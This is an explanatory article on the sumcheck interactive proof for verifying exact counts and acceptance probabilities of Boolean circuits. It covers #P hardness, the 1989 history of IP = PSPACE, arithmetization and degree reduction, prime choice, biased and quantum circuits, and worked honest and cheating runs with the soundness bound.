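# Sumcheck protocols for certifying exact counts and output probabilities of circuits

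## What is claimed when a circuit's output probability is stated exactly, and why is it hard to check?

The sumcheck protocol lets a weak computer verify a very long sum without adding it up. A much more powerful but untrusted computer calculates the sum. The weak computer then asks it a short series of random questions and accepts or rejects the result. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues published the technique behind the protocol in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992). The protocol can verify the number of inputs on which a logic circuit outputs 1, which determines the exact probability that the circuit outputs 1 on a random input. If someone builds the circuit to output 1 exactly when another system makes an error, this probability is that system's failure rate.

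### Circuits and their counts

Here, a circuit is a network of S gates (AND, OR and NOT) that maps n input bits to one output bit. An accepting input is one on which the circuit outputs 1, and the exact count K is the number of accepting inputs. Since there are 2^n possible inputs, the circuit outputs 1 on a uniformly random input with probability K/2^n, called the acceptance probability.

The majority of three bits is 1 when at least two of the bits are 1. The four-gate circuit (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND (x1 OR x2)) computes it. Of the eight inputs, the circuit accepts 011, 101, 110 and 111, so K = 4 and the acceptance probability is 4/8 = 1/2. The count can depend heavily on a single gate. If an AND replaces the OR that joins the two brackets, the circuit accepts only 111, and K drops to 1.

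A claimed value of K takes at most n + 1 binary digits to write down, since K lies between 0 and 2^n. The obvious way to check it is to run the circuit on every input. This is easy for n = 3, but for n = 100 it would take about 40 trillion years at a billion inputs per second. Random sampling gives only an estimate, because even one untested input could change the count by 1.

### Why exact counting is hard

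Counting a circuit's accepting inputs is a problem in the class #P (read "sharp P"). In a #P problem, the task is to count the candidates that meet a condition a program can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Here the candidates are the circuit's inputs, and running the circuit once checks one of them. Lund and colleagues formally define #P as the class of functions f for which some polynomial-time machine that may branch by guessing has exactly f(x) accepting computations on every input x. The best-known #P problem is #SAT, the problem of counting the assignments of true and false that satisfy a Boolean formula.

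Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because anyone who knows the count K also knows whether it is above zero. For formulas, that answers SAT, the problem of deciding whether any satisfying assignment exists. There is good reason to think counting is much harder. The lecture slides *Complexity of Counting* note that a program can quickly find a cycle in a graph if there is one, but no polynomial-time program can count the cycles unless P = NP. (P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time; NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time.) Perfect matchings are another example. Given equal numbers of boys and girls and a list of who likes whom, a fast algorithm can decide whether everyone can be paired off. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that counting the ways to do so is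 as hard as any problem in #P.

By Toda's theorem, a polynomial-time program that could look up exact counts would solve every problem in the polynomial-time hierarchy, a series of classes that starts from NP and is built by alternating "there is" and "for all" conditions. *A Simple Proof of Toda's Theorem* (Fortnow, 2009) proves half of the theorem in a few pages. One problem in the hierarchy, an example in Rutgers University's *Complexity of Computation Lecture 8* (2007), is deciding whether a circuit is the smallest one with its behaviour. An efficient translation turns this problem into a question about how many satisfying assignments a formula has.

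All of this is evidence that the problem is hard, but it isn't a proof. Nobody has ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm for #SAT, though one would also make P equal to NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his own confidence at 96%, up a point that week because Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. They showed that no polynomial-size circuit made only of additions, multiplications and constants can compute the permanent of a matrix (except in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0). The permanent is a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs, and it counts perfect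 matchings when the entries are 0 and 1. The theorem rules out one natural approach to fast counting, but an ordinary program can also manipulate individual bits, and the theorem doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that does so.

A result that pointed the other way had earlier lowered Aaronson's confidence from 97% to 95%. For years researchers had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows like 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. In 3-SAT, each condition in the formula involves at most three variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The algorithm also counts the solutions, so the common statement that counting "takes exponential time" is no longer right for these formulas in the strict sense of "exponential".

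In practice, very little changes. OpenAI announced a parallel result, but Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that its algorithm is just an exhaustive search until the formula reaches 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theoretical gain is even smaller for circuits. The standard translation of a circuit with n inputs and S gates into a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for each gate, so the improved bound is in terms of n + S. If the circuit has many more gates than inputs, that bound may be no better than trying all 2^n inputs.

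### Why a short written proof is unlikely

An exact count K is hard to check, even though hard problems often have answers that are easy to check, because it includes an upper bound as well as a lower bound. Listing five accepting inputs proves that K is at least 5. Proving that K is exactly 5 also requires showing that none of the other 2^n − 5 inputs is accepted, and there is no obvious short proof of this.

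The extreme case is K = 0, the claim that a formula is unsatisfiable. Suppose every true claim of this kind had a short proof that a program could check in polynomial time. Unsatisfiability is complete for coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short checkable proof, so a fast translation turns any coNP problem into the question of whether some formula has K = 0. A short proof of unsatisfiability would then prove a "yes" answer to the original problem, and every coNP problem would be in NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" gives the reverse inclusion, so NP would equal coNP. Few complexity theorists expect that, but nobody has refuted it, and refuting it would also prove P ≠ NP.

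The argument is about *every* claim, and many individual claims do have short proofs. *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (Babai, 1990) illustrates this with a fable. King Arthur wants to marry 150 knights to 150 ladies, with mutual interest in each couple, and the magician Merlin sees that it can't be done. Merlin first offers a stack of 150! diagrams, one for each possible pairing, each with a bad couple marked, and Arthur rejects it. Merlin then shows him 79 knights who are interested in only 78 ladies between them, which Arthur can check in minutes. An obstacle of this form exists whenever the number of perfect matchings is zero. Arthur next wants to seat the knights at the Round Table so that no one sits beside an enemy. This is also impossible, but Merlin knows of no compact obstacle that would prove it to Arthur.

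Anyone who claims an exact count is generally in the same position as Merlin with the seating plan. Existing formats for written proofs of a count are useful on many formulas, but none guarantees a short proof.

### Proof by questioning

Unlike a written proof, an interactive proof is not a fixed text and does not give the checker absolute certainty. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff proposed the idea in the mid-1980s, and László Babai did so independently.

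A prover and a verifier exchange messages in rounds, and then the verifier accepts or rejects a claim that both knew from the start. The prover is untrusted and has no limit on its computing time. The verifier is trusted and must finish in polynomial time, but it can toss coins. In the lecture notes *IP = PSPACE*, the claim for counting has the form "this formula has exactly k satisfying assignments".

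The exchange is a proof if it satisfies two conditions, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if the claim is true, a prover that follows the rules will get the verifier to accept. The general definition requires this with probability at least 2/3, but in the protocol for counts the probability is 1. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim with only a small probability, whatever the prover does and however much computing power it has. The largest such probability is the soundness error. The general definition allows an error of 1/3, which repetition reduces quickly. If true claims always pass, the verifier can run the protocol 20 times with fresh coin flips and accept only if every run passes, which brings the error below one in three billion.

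An older example shows how random questions can help prove statements for which no short written proof is known. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. A relabelling proves that two graphs are isomorphic, but nobody knows how to write a short proof for every pair that is not. In 1987 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published an interactive proof. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs by tossing a coin, shuffles its labels at random, sends the result to the prover and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph gives no information about the coin toss, so the prover can only guess, and the probability of twenty right answers in a row is less than one in a million.

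### November and December 1989

Despite that example, the general belief, as Lund and colleagues recall it, was that interactive proofs could verify little beyond NP and, in particular, could not handle coNP-complete problems such as unsatisfiability. If that were true, they could not verify that K = 0, and so could not verify exact counts in general.

A 1988 theorem of Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser seemed to support this. They constructed an oracle, an imaginary black box that answers a fixed set of questions in a single step, such that some coNP problem has no interactive proof when every machine has access to the box. An argument that works equally well with any box attached therefore cannot show that every coNP problem has an interactive proof, and nearly all the standard arguments of the time were of that sort. The theorem left open whether coNP has interactive proofs without the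 box. Babai called the result an "emotional barrier".

On November 27, 1989, Noam Nisan e-mailed a few friends that the permanent has an interactive proof with several provers, whom the verifier questions separately so that they cannot coordinate their answers. Relative to Fortnow and Sipser's oracle, coNP was known to have no interactive proofs, with one prover or several, so Nisan's proof had to use a technique to which such oracle results do not apply. This suggested the technique might also work with one prover. Fortnow kept pursuing this possibility, and on December 11, in Chicago, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had a single-prover protocol for the permanent. They announced it by e-mail two days later. Every #P problem reduces to the permanent, so the protocol gave interactive proofs for every exact count in #P and, by Toda's theorem, for the whole polynomial-time hierarchy.

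A race followed, in which Babai thought a dozen competitors might be a "modest underestimate". Adi Shamir won on December 26 by proving that interactive proofs cover exactly PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. During the race, Babai and Fortnow, and also Shamir, showed how to rewrite a Boolean formula as a polynomial and verify its number of satisfying assignments directly, without going through the permanent.

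That rewriting also helps explain why the oracle was no obstacle. It works through a formula gate by gate, and an oracle is a black box with no visible gates to rewrite. Lund and colleagues suggested something similar, that the algebraic description of #P fails when oracles are present.

### Arithmetic modulo a prime

The polynomials in these protocols take values in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero. The integers modulo a prime p form such a field, with each sum, difference or product replaced by its remainder after division by p. Modulo 11, for instance, 7 + 9 = 5 and 3 × 4 = 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 4.

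Working with remainders can lose information about a count. Modulo 3, for example, the majority circuit's count of 4 looks the same as a count of 1. Choosing p larger than 2^n prevents this, because K never exceeds 2^n and so its remainder is K itself. For three input bits, p = 11 is large enough.

The protocol depends on the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable over a field has at most d roots (Beame and Lowd, 2004, *IP, PH, and PSPACE*). Each root r lets one divide out a factor (x − r), and a polynomial of degree d can have at most d such factors. Two different polynomials f and g of degree at most d agree exactly where f − g is zero, so they agree at no more than d points. For example, modulo 11, x² and x + 2 agree only at x = 2 and x = 10. The modulus must be prime for this bound to hold. Modulo 8, where division can fail, x² − 1 has degree 2 but four roots: 1, 3,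 5 and 7.

If a verifier picks a random element of a field of size p, two different polynomials of degree at most d have the same value there with probability at most d/p. For polynomials of degree 100 and p above 2^100, a single random check fails to tell them apart with probability below 10^-28. Circuits have no comparable guarantee, because two circuits on 100 input bits can differ on a single input. That difference changes the count by one, but a check at a random input detects it with probability only 2^-100.

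## How does a claim about a circuit become a sum of polynomial values?

The count K is the sum of the circuit's outputs, each 0 or 1, over all 2^n inputs. Since random checks work on low-degree polynomials but not on circuits, the protocol replaces the circuit with a polynomial that has the same value on every 0/1 input. The sum stays the same, but the polynomial can also be evaluated when the inputs are other elements of the field. Complexity theorists call this replacement arithmetization.

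### From gates to a polynomial

Each kind of gate has its own rule:

- NOT a becomes 1 − a
- a AND b becomes ab
- a OR b becomes a + b − ab

All three rules give the right answer when a and b are 0 or 1. The rule for OR follows from the other two, because a OR b is false only when a and b are both false. Its polynomial is therefore 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which multiplies out to a + b − ab.

The translation goes through the circuit gate by gate, starting from the inputs. In the majority circuit, (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND (x1 OR x2)), the inner OR becomes x1 + x2 − x1x2. The AND with x3 turns this into x1x3 + x2x3 − x1x2x3. The other bracket is x1x2, and the last OR adds the two brackets and subtracts their product:

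x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 − x1x2x3 − x1²x2x3 − x1x2²x3 + x1²x2²x3

Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, deleting the exponents changes nothing on 0/1 inputs. The last four terms then collapse into −2x1x2x3, which leaves the majority polynomial:

x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 − 2x1x2x3

If at most one of the three bits is 1, every product is 0, so the polynomial is 0. If exactly two are 1, one pairwise product is 1 and the other products are 0, so the polynomial is 1. If all three are 1, the polynomial is 3 − 2 = 1. The eight values are therefore four 0s and four 1s, which add up to 4, the circuit's exact count.

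Deleting the exponents can change the polynomial's value when the inputs are not all 0 or 1. At x1 = x2 = 2 and x3 = 1, for example, the seven-term polynomial equals 4 and the majority polynomial equals 0. The seven-term polynomial also depends on the wiring, so another circuit for majority could produce a different one. The majority polynomial depends only on the function, because it is the multilinear extension of majority, the only polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable that agrees with the function on all 0/1 inputs. Two points determine a straight line, so the values at 0 and 1 fix the polynomial along one variable, then along the next, until it is fixed everywhere.

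### How the degree gets out of hand

The verifier can evaluate a large circuit's polynomial at a point without multiplying it out, by putting field elements on the input wires and doing a few additions and multiplications per gate. The difficulty is that the polynomial's degree can become large. AND and OR gates both multiply their two inputs, so the output's degree is the sum of the inputs' degrees.

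This is harmless in a formula, where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. The degree of a formula's polynomial is at most the number of times variables appear in the formula. But in a circuit, one wire can lead to several gates, and both inputs of a gate can depend on the same earlier wire. Take a comparator, a pair of gates that sorts two bits by sending a AND b to one wire and a OR b to the other. If a and b both have degree d in x1, both outputs have degree 2d. A sorting network consists of layers of comparators, and if it has an odd number of inputs, its middle output is their majority. Each layer can double the degree, so a few hundred gates can raise it above 2^100. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, which adapts the sumcheck protocol to a working counting program, also warn that the degree can be exponential in the height of the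 circuit.

The protocol fails with a degree this high for two reasons. Random checks are useless when the degree is close to p. The prover also has to send the verifier polynomials in one variable, and the verifier cannot read 2^100 coefficients.

### Extra variables, or degree reduction

One solution is to give every gate its own variable. If y is the claimed output of an AND gate with inputs a and b, the expression y·ab + (1 − y)(1 − ab) equals 1 when y is correct and 0 when it isn't. The other gates have similar expressions. The product of all S gate expressions and the output gate's variable is 1 if every gate variable is correct and the circuit outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Each input has exactly one correct setting of the gate variables, so summing this product over all 0/1 values of the inputs and gate variables still gives K.

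The degree is now small, since a variable appears only in the expressions of the gates that its wire touches. If no wire leads to more than three gate inputs, no variable has a degree above 4. But the sum now has 2^(n+S) terms instead of 2^n. Majority has 2^7 = 128 terms, of which 124 are zero, and a circuit with 30 inputs and 1,000 gates has 2^1030 instead of about a billion. The verifier can handle this because it asks about only 1,030 variables instead of 30, but a prover that adds the terms one by one cannot.

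The alternative is degree reduction, which keeps the original variables and replaces x² by x along the way. To make a polynomial P linear in one variable x, take the straight line through its values at x = 0 and x = 1:

(1 − x)·P(0) + x·P(1)

In *The sum-check protocol*, lecture notes from Penn State University, Wu calls this the linearization operator. It turns x² into (1 − x)·0 + x·1 = x and never changes a polynomial's value on a 0/1 input.

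The verifier cannot carry out all these reductions alone, because each value of the reduced polynomial depends on two values of P, and reducing n variables takes up to 2^n values. Instead, the prover does the work and the verifier checks each reduction at a random point. Suppose the prover claims that the reduced polynomial has the value v at x = s, with all other variables fixed. The prover sends a one-variable polynomial q, which should equal P as a polynomial in x. The verifier checks that (1 − s)·q(0) + s·q(1) = v, picks a random field element r, and continues with the claim that P(r) = q(r). If v is wrong, any q that passes the check must differ from P, and the two are unlikely to agree at r.

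Both ideas go back to the race of December 1989 and its aftermath. Lund and colleagues credit Adi Shamir with using dummy variables to keep the degree low in the proof that interactive proofs cover PSPACE, and Alexander Shen with the later degree-reduction operator. Couillard and colleagues use Shen's approach in their protocol, CPCertify. They reduce the degree in every variable after every AND and OR gate, so no polynomial in the protocol has degree above 2 in any variable. This takes up to n checks per gate. The Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum (GKR) protocol instead avoids high degrees by handling the circuit one layer at a time.

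### How large the prime must be

A prime that is too small leaves the count ambiguous, as 3 did for majority. Couillard and colleagues' program works modulo the prime 2^61 − 1, which suits 64-bit processors. Eight times this prime is 2^64 − 8, so for circuits with 64 input bits, the program could not distinguish one that rejects every input from one that accepts all but eight.

A prime above 2^n removes the ambiguity, as does a prime above any smaller known upper bound on K. There is always a prime between 2^n and 2^(n+1), and the verifier doesn't have to search for it. In Lund and colleagues' protocol for the permanent, the prover picks a prime in the required range and sends a short proof that it is prime. The larger prime makes arithmetic slower, because with 1,000 input bits, each field element takes 16 machine words instead of one.

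Choosing the prime at random avoids that drawback, as Couillard and colleagues point out, although their program does not yet support it. The prover first states the count as an ordinary whole number, and the verifier then picks a random prime p. A false claim survives only if p divides the difference between the claimed count and the true one. With 1,000 input bits, this difference is at most 2^1000, so at most 15 primes above 2^63 can divide it. There are more than 2 × 10^17 primes between 2^63 and 2^64, so a verifier choosing from that range picks one of those 15 with a probability below 10^-16. The prover must state the count before p is chosen, because a prover that knew p could add it to the true count and the false claim would pass every check.

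### Biased bits

So far every input has been equally likely. Now suppose the input bits are independent and bit i is 1 with probability b_i, its bias. The probability that the circuit outputs 1 is then the value of its multilinear extension at the biases. For majority with fair bits, this is 3·(1/4) − 2·(1/8) = 1/2, as before. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.1, it is 3·0.01 − 2·0.001 = 0.028. This matches a direct calculation, in which exactly two 1s occur with probability 3·0.1·0.1·0.9 = 0.027 and three 1s with probability 0.001.

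The identity holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the average of a product of independent bits is the product of their averages. For example, the average of x1x2 is b1b2. The polynomial's average over random bits therefore equals its value at the bits' averages. Since the polynomial is always 0 or 1 on bits, its average is the probability that it equals 1.

The argument fails for any term in which a variable appears twice, because a bit is not independent of itself. The circuit "x AND x" outputs x, so if x has a bias of 0.1, the output does too, but the polynomial x² equals 0.01 at x = 0.1. The same error affects the seven-term polynomial for majority. At x1 = x2 = x3 = 1/2 its value is 17/32 instead of 16/32, because the two brackets of the circuit share x1 and x2, while the rule for OR treats the brackets as independent.

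Electrical engineers had found all this well before interactive proofs existed. In *Probabilistic Treatment of General Combinational Networks*, Parker and McCluskey (1975) turned Boolean operations into algebra to calculate the probability that a logic network outputs 1, given the probability that each input is 1. Savir (1990) lists their rules, including "exponent suppression", which replaces every power of a probability with the probability itself. Engineers who tested chips with random inputs wanted to know how likely a random input pattern is to expose a given fault. This is the acceptance probability of a circuit that compares the faulty chip with a sound one and outputs 1 when they differ.

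### A count as a single value

When every bias is 1/2, the identity implies that the multilinear extension equals K/2^n at the point (1/2, …, 1/2). The same holds in the field, where 1/2 means the element that gives 1 when doubled, which is 6 modulo 11. The majority polynomial at (6, 6, 6) is 3·36 − 2·216 = −324, which is 6 modulo 11, or 1/2 again. Multiplying by 2³ gives 48, which is 4 modulo 11, the correct count.

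A claim about 2^n inputs is thus equivalent to a claim about one value of one polynomial. CPCertify starts from this value and works down through the gates. The verifier needs the prover because evaluating the multilinear extension of an arbitrary circuit is as hard as counting its accepting inputs. The polynomial that the verifier can evaluate quickly still has exponents greater than 1, so it gives the wrong answer at that point.

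Another method for biased bits keeps the exponents. It multiplies the circuit's polynomial by the probability of each input, written as a product of n factors b_i·x_i + (1 − b_i)(1 − x_i), and sums over all 0/1 inputs. The sum uses only the polynomial's values on these inputs, so any polynomial that agrees with the circuit there works. The factors raise the degree in each variable by only 1.

Biases require a larger prime p. If every bias is a multiple of 1/D, the probability is a fraction with denominator D^n, and p must exceed D^n to identify the numerator. With three bits of bias 0.1, D is 10, the probability is 28/1000, and p must exceed 1,000.

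### Conditional probabilities and correlated inputs

The probability that a circuit outputs 1 given some condition is the number of inputs that satisfy the condition and make the circuit output 1, divided by the number that satisfy the condition. For example, the majority of three fair bits is 1 with probability 3/4 given that x1 = 1, since three of the four inputs with x1 = 1 have a majority of 1. The verifier runs the protocol once for each of the two counts, so the chance of accepting a false ratio is at most the sum of the two soundness errors.

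The protocol can also verify the average of a circuit's numeric output. If several output bits form a binary number, its average is a weighted sum of the probabilities that each bit is 1, with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on. The same weights combine the polynomials of the output bits into one polynomial, and a single run of the protocol can verify its sum.

The identity for biased bits assumes that the bits are independent. If the inputs are correlated, a sampling circuit can generate them from a seed of m fair random bits. Connecting its n output bits to the original circuit's inputs gives a single circuit with m independent input bits. The number of seeds this circuit accepts, divided by 2^m, is the probability that the original circuit accepts.

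For example, let x1 and x2 be fair bits and let x3 equal x1 AND x2. The sampling circuit has two seed bits and one gate. Majority outputs 1 only when both seed bits are 1, so the probability is 1/4. Putting the three biases (1/2, 1/2 and 1/4) into the majority polynomial gives 3/8, which is wrong because x3 depends on the other two bits.

With fair seed bits, every probability is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2, so a circuit can only approximate a probability of 1/3. Using a seed bit that equals 1 with probability 1/3 solves this problem. A more serious limitation is that the result holds only for the distribution the sampling circuit generates. If that circuit is a poor model of the inputs a system receives in use, the proof is still valid but doesn't establish the probability for those inputs.

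### Quantum circuits

A quantum circuit assigns each possible output an amplitude, a number whose squared size is the probability of that output. In *Quantum computing and polynomial equations over the finite field Z_2*, Dawson, Haselgrove and colleagues showed that amplitudes can also be computed by counting. They build circuits from Toffoli gates, which act on bits like ordinary logic gates, and Hadamard gates, which each split the computation into two branches. A circuit with h Hadamard gates has 2^h paths, and each path contributes either +1 or −1, divided by the square root of 2^h. The amplitude of an output is the number of positive paths that lead to it minus the number of negative ones, divided by the square root of 2^h. Their example has four Hadamard gates and 16 paths. Two paths lead from 000 back to 000, both positive, so the amplitude is 2/4 = 1/2 and the probability is 1/4.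 In general the verifier needs both counts, but *Quantum circuits and low-degree polynomials over F_2* (2016) describes circuits for which one is enough. The amplitude of these circuits is proportional to the number of inputs where a polynomial equals 0 minus the number where it equals 1, and either number determines the other.

### Distances and entropies

Some natural claims about probabilities are not about sums of this kind. One example is a claim about the exact statistical distance, or total variation distance, between the output distributions of two sampling circuits with m seed bits each. This distance is the usual measure of how different two distributions are. To compute it, we count the seeds that produce each possible output y in the first circuit and in the second, and take the absolute value of the difference. We then add these values over all y and divide by 2·2^m.

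The absolute value makes the claim hard to write as a sum of polynomial values. Each term contains the difference between two counts, each of which is a sum over all seeds. The absolute value can't be dropped, because the differences would then always add up to zero. A finite field has no positive or negative numbers (modulo 11, −3 and 8 are the same element), so no simple polynomial can remove the sign.

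Squaring the differences would reduce the problem to counting pairs of seeds. The square of the number of seeds that produce y is the number of pairs of seeds that both produce y. Summing over all y gives the number of pairs with matching outputs, and an ordinary circuit can check whether a pair matches. The squared Euclidean distance between the two distributions therefore needs only three counts of matching pairs: those with both seeds fed to the first circuit, both to the second, and one to each.

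The statistical distance is easier to handle when the probability of each output is easy to compute, because a circuit can then compute both probabilities and compare them. This holds for product distributions, in which all bits are independent. *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* (2022) proves that computing the exact distance between two product distributions is #P-complete, which means that the problem is in #P and as hard as any problem there. Because it is in #P, sumcheck can verify the answer. According to *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* (2024), earlier work showed that for the distributions of arbitrary sampling circuits, even approximating the distance to within a small error is hard for SZK, a class of problems whose interactive proofs reveal almost nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

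Shannon entropy has the same structure, with a logarithm in place of the absolute value. It is the sum of −p·log p over all outputs, where p is the probability of the output. Security researchers use it to measure how much a program's visible output reveals about a secret. *Scalable Precise Computation of Shannon Entropy* (2025) notes that an exact calculation can take a separate count for every possible output, or up to 2^k counts for k output bits. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) shows that checking only whether the leak stays below some limit is still at least as hard as the counting problem of deciding whether a circuit accepts more than half of its inputs, even for programs without loops. Since logarithms are usually irrational, a claim about entropy also has to state how many digits it covers.

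These claims still have interactive proofs. A program can go through the outputs one at a time, count the seeds for each, and add the result to a running total. This takes exponential time but only polynomial memory, so Shamir's theorem applies. Its proof rewrites the program's computation as a formula with the quantifiers "for all x" and "there is an x". On bits, "for all x" means that the formula holds for x = 0 AND for x = 1, so its polynomial is P(0)·P(1). "There is an x" means that it holds for x = 0 OR for x = 1, which gives 1 − (1 − P(0))(1 − P(1)).

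Each quantifier can double the degree in all the remaining variables, just as a layer of comparators does, so the proof reduces the degree after each quantifier. The verifier still finishes in polynomial time. The prover has more work than with a plain count, because the quantified formula describes the memory of a whole computation and has far more variables than the circuit had inputs. In the standard translation, the number of variables grows with the square of the memory.

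## How can a verifier check a sum of 2^n terms without adding them up?

The prover claims that a polynomial f that matches the circuit on every 0/1 input sums to K over all 2^n of those inputs. Each round of the sumcheck protocol replaces the current claim with one about a sum with half as many terms. After n rounds, only one term is left, and the verifier computes it itself.

The simplest way to halve the sum doesn't work. The verifier could ask for the separate sums over inputs with x1 = 0 and inputs with x1 = 1, and check that they add up to K. It would then toss a coin to pick one half and repeat the process with x2. If K is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, but a dishonest prover can keep the other half correct, and the coin picks that half with probability 1/2. After n rounds the verifier has tested only one random input, so its chance of catching a false count may be only 2^-n.

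Sumcheck avoids this by choosing the value of x1 from the whole field instead of from 0 and 1. The polynomial has a value at x1 = 10, for example, even though the circuit accepts only 0 and 1 as inputs. If the prover is wrong about either half, it will also be wrong at almost every other value of x1.

### One round

Let d be the largest degree of f in any one variable. At the start of round i, the variables x1 to x(i−1) have fixed values r1 to r(i−1), and there is a current claim about the sum over the remaining variables. In round 1 nothing is fixed yet, and the current claim is K. The round has three steps:

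1. The prover leaves x_i as a variable X and adds up f over all 0/1 values of the variables after it. This gives a polynomial g_i(X) in one variable, and the prover sends its coefficients.
2. The verifier checks that g_i has degree at most d and that g_i(0) + g_i(1) equals the current claim.
3. The verifier picks a random field element r_i, the challenge, and sends it to the prover. The new current claim is g_i(r_i).

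After round n every variable has a value. The verifier evaluates f(r1, …, rn) on its own and accepts if the result equals the last claim.

An honest prover passes every check because g_i(0) is the part of the sum with x_i = 0 and g_i(1) is the part with x_i = 1, so they add up to the current claim. The value g_i(r_i) is the sum checked in the next round.

The verifier uses the circuit only in the final evaluation. Before that, it only checks that the prover's messages are consistent with each other, and a prover can make up consistent messages for any total.

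### An honest run

The majority polynomial, x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 − 2x1x2x3, has degree 1 in each variable and adds up to 4 over the eight inputs. To find the first message, the prover sets x1 = X and adds up the polynomial over the four values of the other two bits. It is 0 when both bits are 0, X in each of the two cases where exactly one is 1, and X + X + 1 − 2X = 1 when both are 1. The sum is 2X + 1.

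Here is the whole run modulo 101, with 10, 7 and 5 as the challenges:

| Round | Prover's message | Check at 0 and 1 | Challenge | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2X + 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 10 | 21 |
| 2 | X + 10 | 10 + 11 = 21 | 7 | 17 |
| 3 | 70 + 79X | 70 + 48 = 17 | 5 | 61 |

The verifier then evaluates the majority polynomial at (10, 7, 5). This gives 70 + 50 + 35 − 700 = −545, which is 61 modulo 101, so the verifier accepts.

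### A false claim

Now suppose the prover claims that the count is 5. It can't send 2X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so it sends 3X + 1, whose values are 1 and 4, and the check passes. But 3X + 1 and 2X + 1 are equal only at X = 0. If the challenge is 0, the new claim is true and the prover can be honest from then on. The new claim is false for any of the other 100 challenges.

The challenge 10 commits the prover to a claim of 31, but the true value is 21. The prover has to send another false polynomial, such as 11X + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 21, which sum to 31. The challenge 7 turns this into a claim of 87 instead of 17. In the last round the prover can send 70 + 48X, which passes again, and the challenge 5 leads to a final claim of 7. The verifier computes the value itself, gets 61, and rejects.

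This prover passed every check except the last. It would have succeeded if any of the three challenges had been 0, which happens with probability 1 − (100/101)³, or about 2.94%.

Rejection shows that the prover broke the rules, but the claim may still be true. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) contain an example, where it illustrates why the final evaluation is needed. Working modulo 7, a prover correctly claims that x1 + x2 adds up to 4 over the four 0/1 inputs and sends an honest first message. After the challenge 5, it should send 5 + X but sends 4X, which passes the check because its values at 0 and 1 also add up to 4. The last challenge is 3, where 4X is 5 but the correct value, 5 + X, is 1, so the verifier rejects even though the claimed sum is correct.

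### Why the soundness error is at most nd/p

The proof follows the current claim from round to round. The claim is true if it equals the actual sum of f over the variables not yet fixed. If the prover's count is wrong but the verifier accepts, the claim starts out false and ends up true, because the verifier checks it against f(r1, …, rn) before accepting. The claim must therefore change from false to true in some round.

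In the first round where a false claim leads to a true one, let g be the polynomial the prover sent and h the one an honest prover would have sent. The values of g at 0 and 1 add up to the false claim, and those of h add up to the true sum, so g and h are different polynomials. But the new claim g(r) is true, so g(r) = h(r). Since g and h agree at no more than d points and the prover sent g before it knew r, the probability of this is at most d/p. This could happen in any of the n rounds, so the total probability is at most nd/p.

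The argument holds even if the prover adapts each message to all earlier challenges. It also holds however much computing power the prover has, because two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points.

For majority modulo 101, the bound is 3/101, or 2.97%, just above the 2.94% that the dishonest prover achieved. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026) shows that the sum of the degrees can replace nd when the variables have different degrees. The seven-term polynomial that comes directly from the majority circuit's wiring has degrees 2, 2 and 1, so its bound is 5/101.

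### What it costs the verifier

A modulus of 101 is only good for illustration. For a formula with 40 variables (n = 40), each appearing at most 20 times (d = 20), using the prime 2^61 − 1 gives a soundness error of at most 800/(2^61 − 1), or about 3.5 in 10^16.

A polynomial of degree 20 has 21 coefficients, so the prover sends 40 × 21 = 840 field elements, which take less than 7 kB at eight bytes each. The verifier could compute one coefficient of each message from the current claim, which is why MIT counts only d elements per round. The verifier sends 40 challenges, or 320 bytes.

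The checks at 0 and 1 need only additions, because g(0) is the constant coefficient and g(1) is the sum of all the coefficients. Evaluating each message at the challenge takes 20 multiplications, or 800 for all 40 messages. For the final evaluation, the verifier substitutes the 40 challenges for the formula's variables and does one multiplication per AND or OR gate. The formula contains at most 800 occurrences of variables and therefore at most 799 such gates. In total, the verifier does fewer than 1,600 multiplications to check a sum of 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) terms.

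The number of rounds is harder to reduce. Lund and colleagues note that it can be cut by a constant factor, but that a protocol for the permanent with a fixed number of rounds would make the polynomial-time hierarchy collapse, so that all its levels beyond a certain point would be the same class. Few theorists expect this. Since every #P problem reduces to counting a formula's satisfying assignments, a sumcheck protocol for that count with a fixed number of rounds would also make the hierarchy collapse.

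### What the error is a probability of

The soundness error is a probability over the verifier's challenges only. The circuit, the claimed count and the prover's strategy are fixed before the verifier draws its challenges uniformly and independently. The bound holds for every circuit and every strategy, so it requires no assumption about which circuits are typical.

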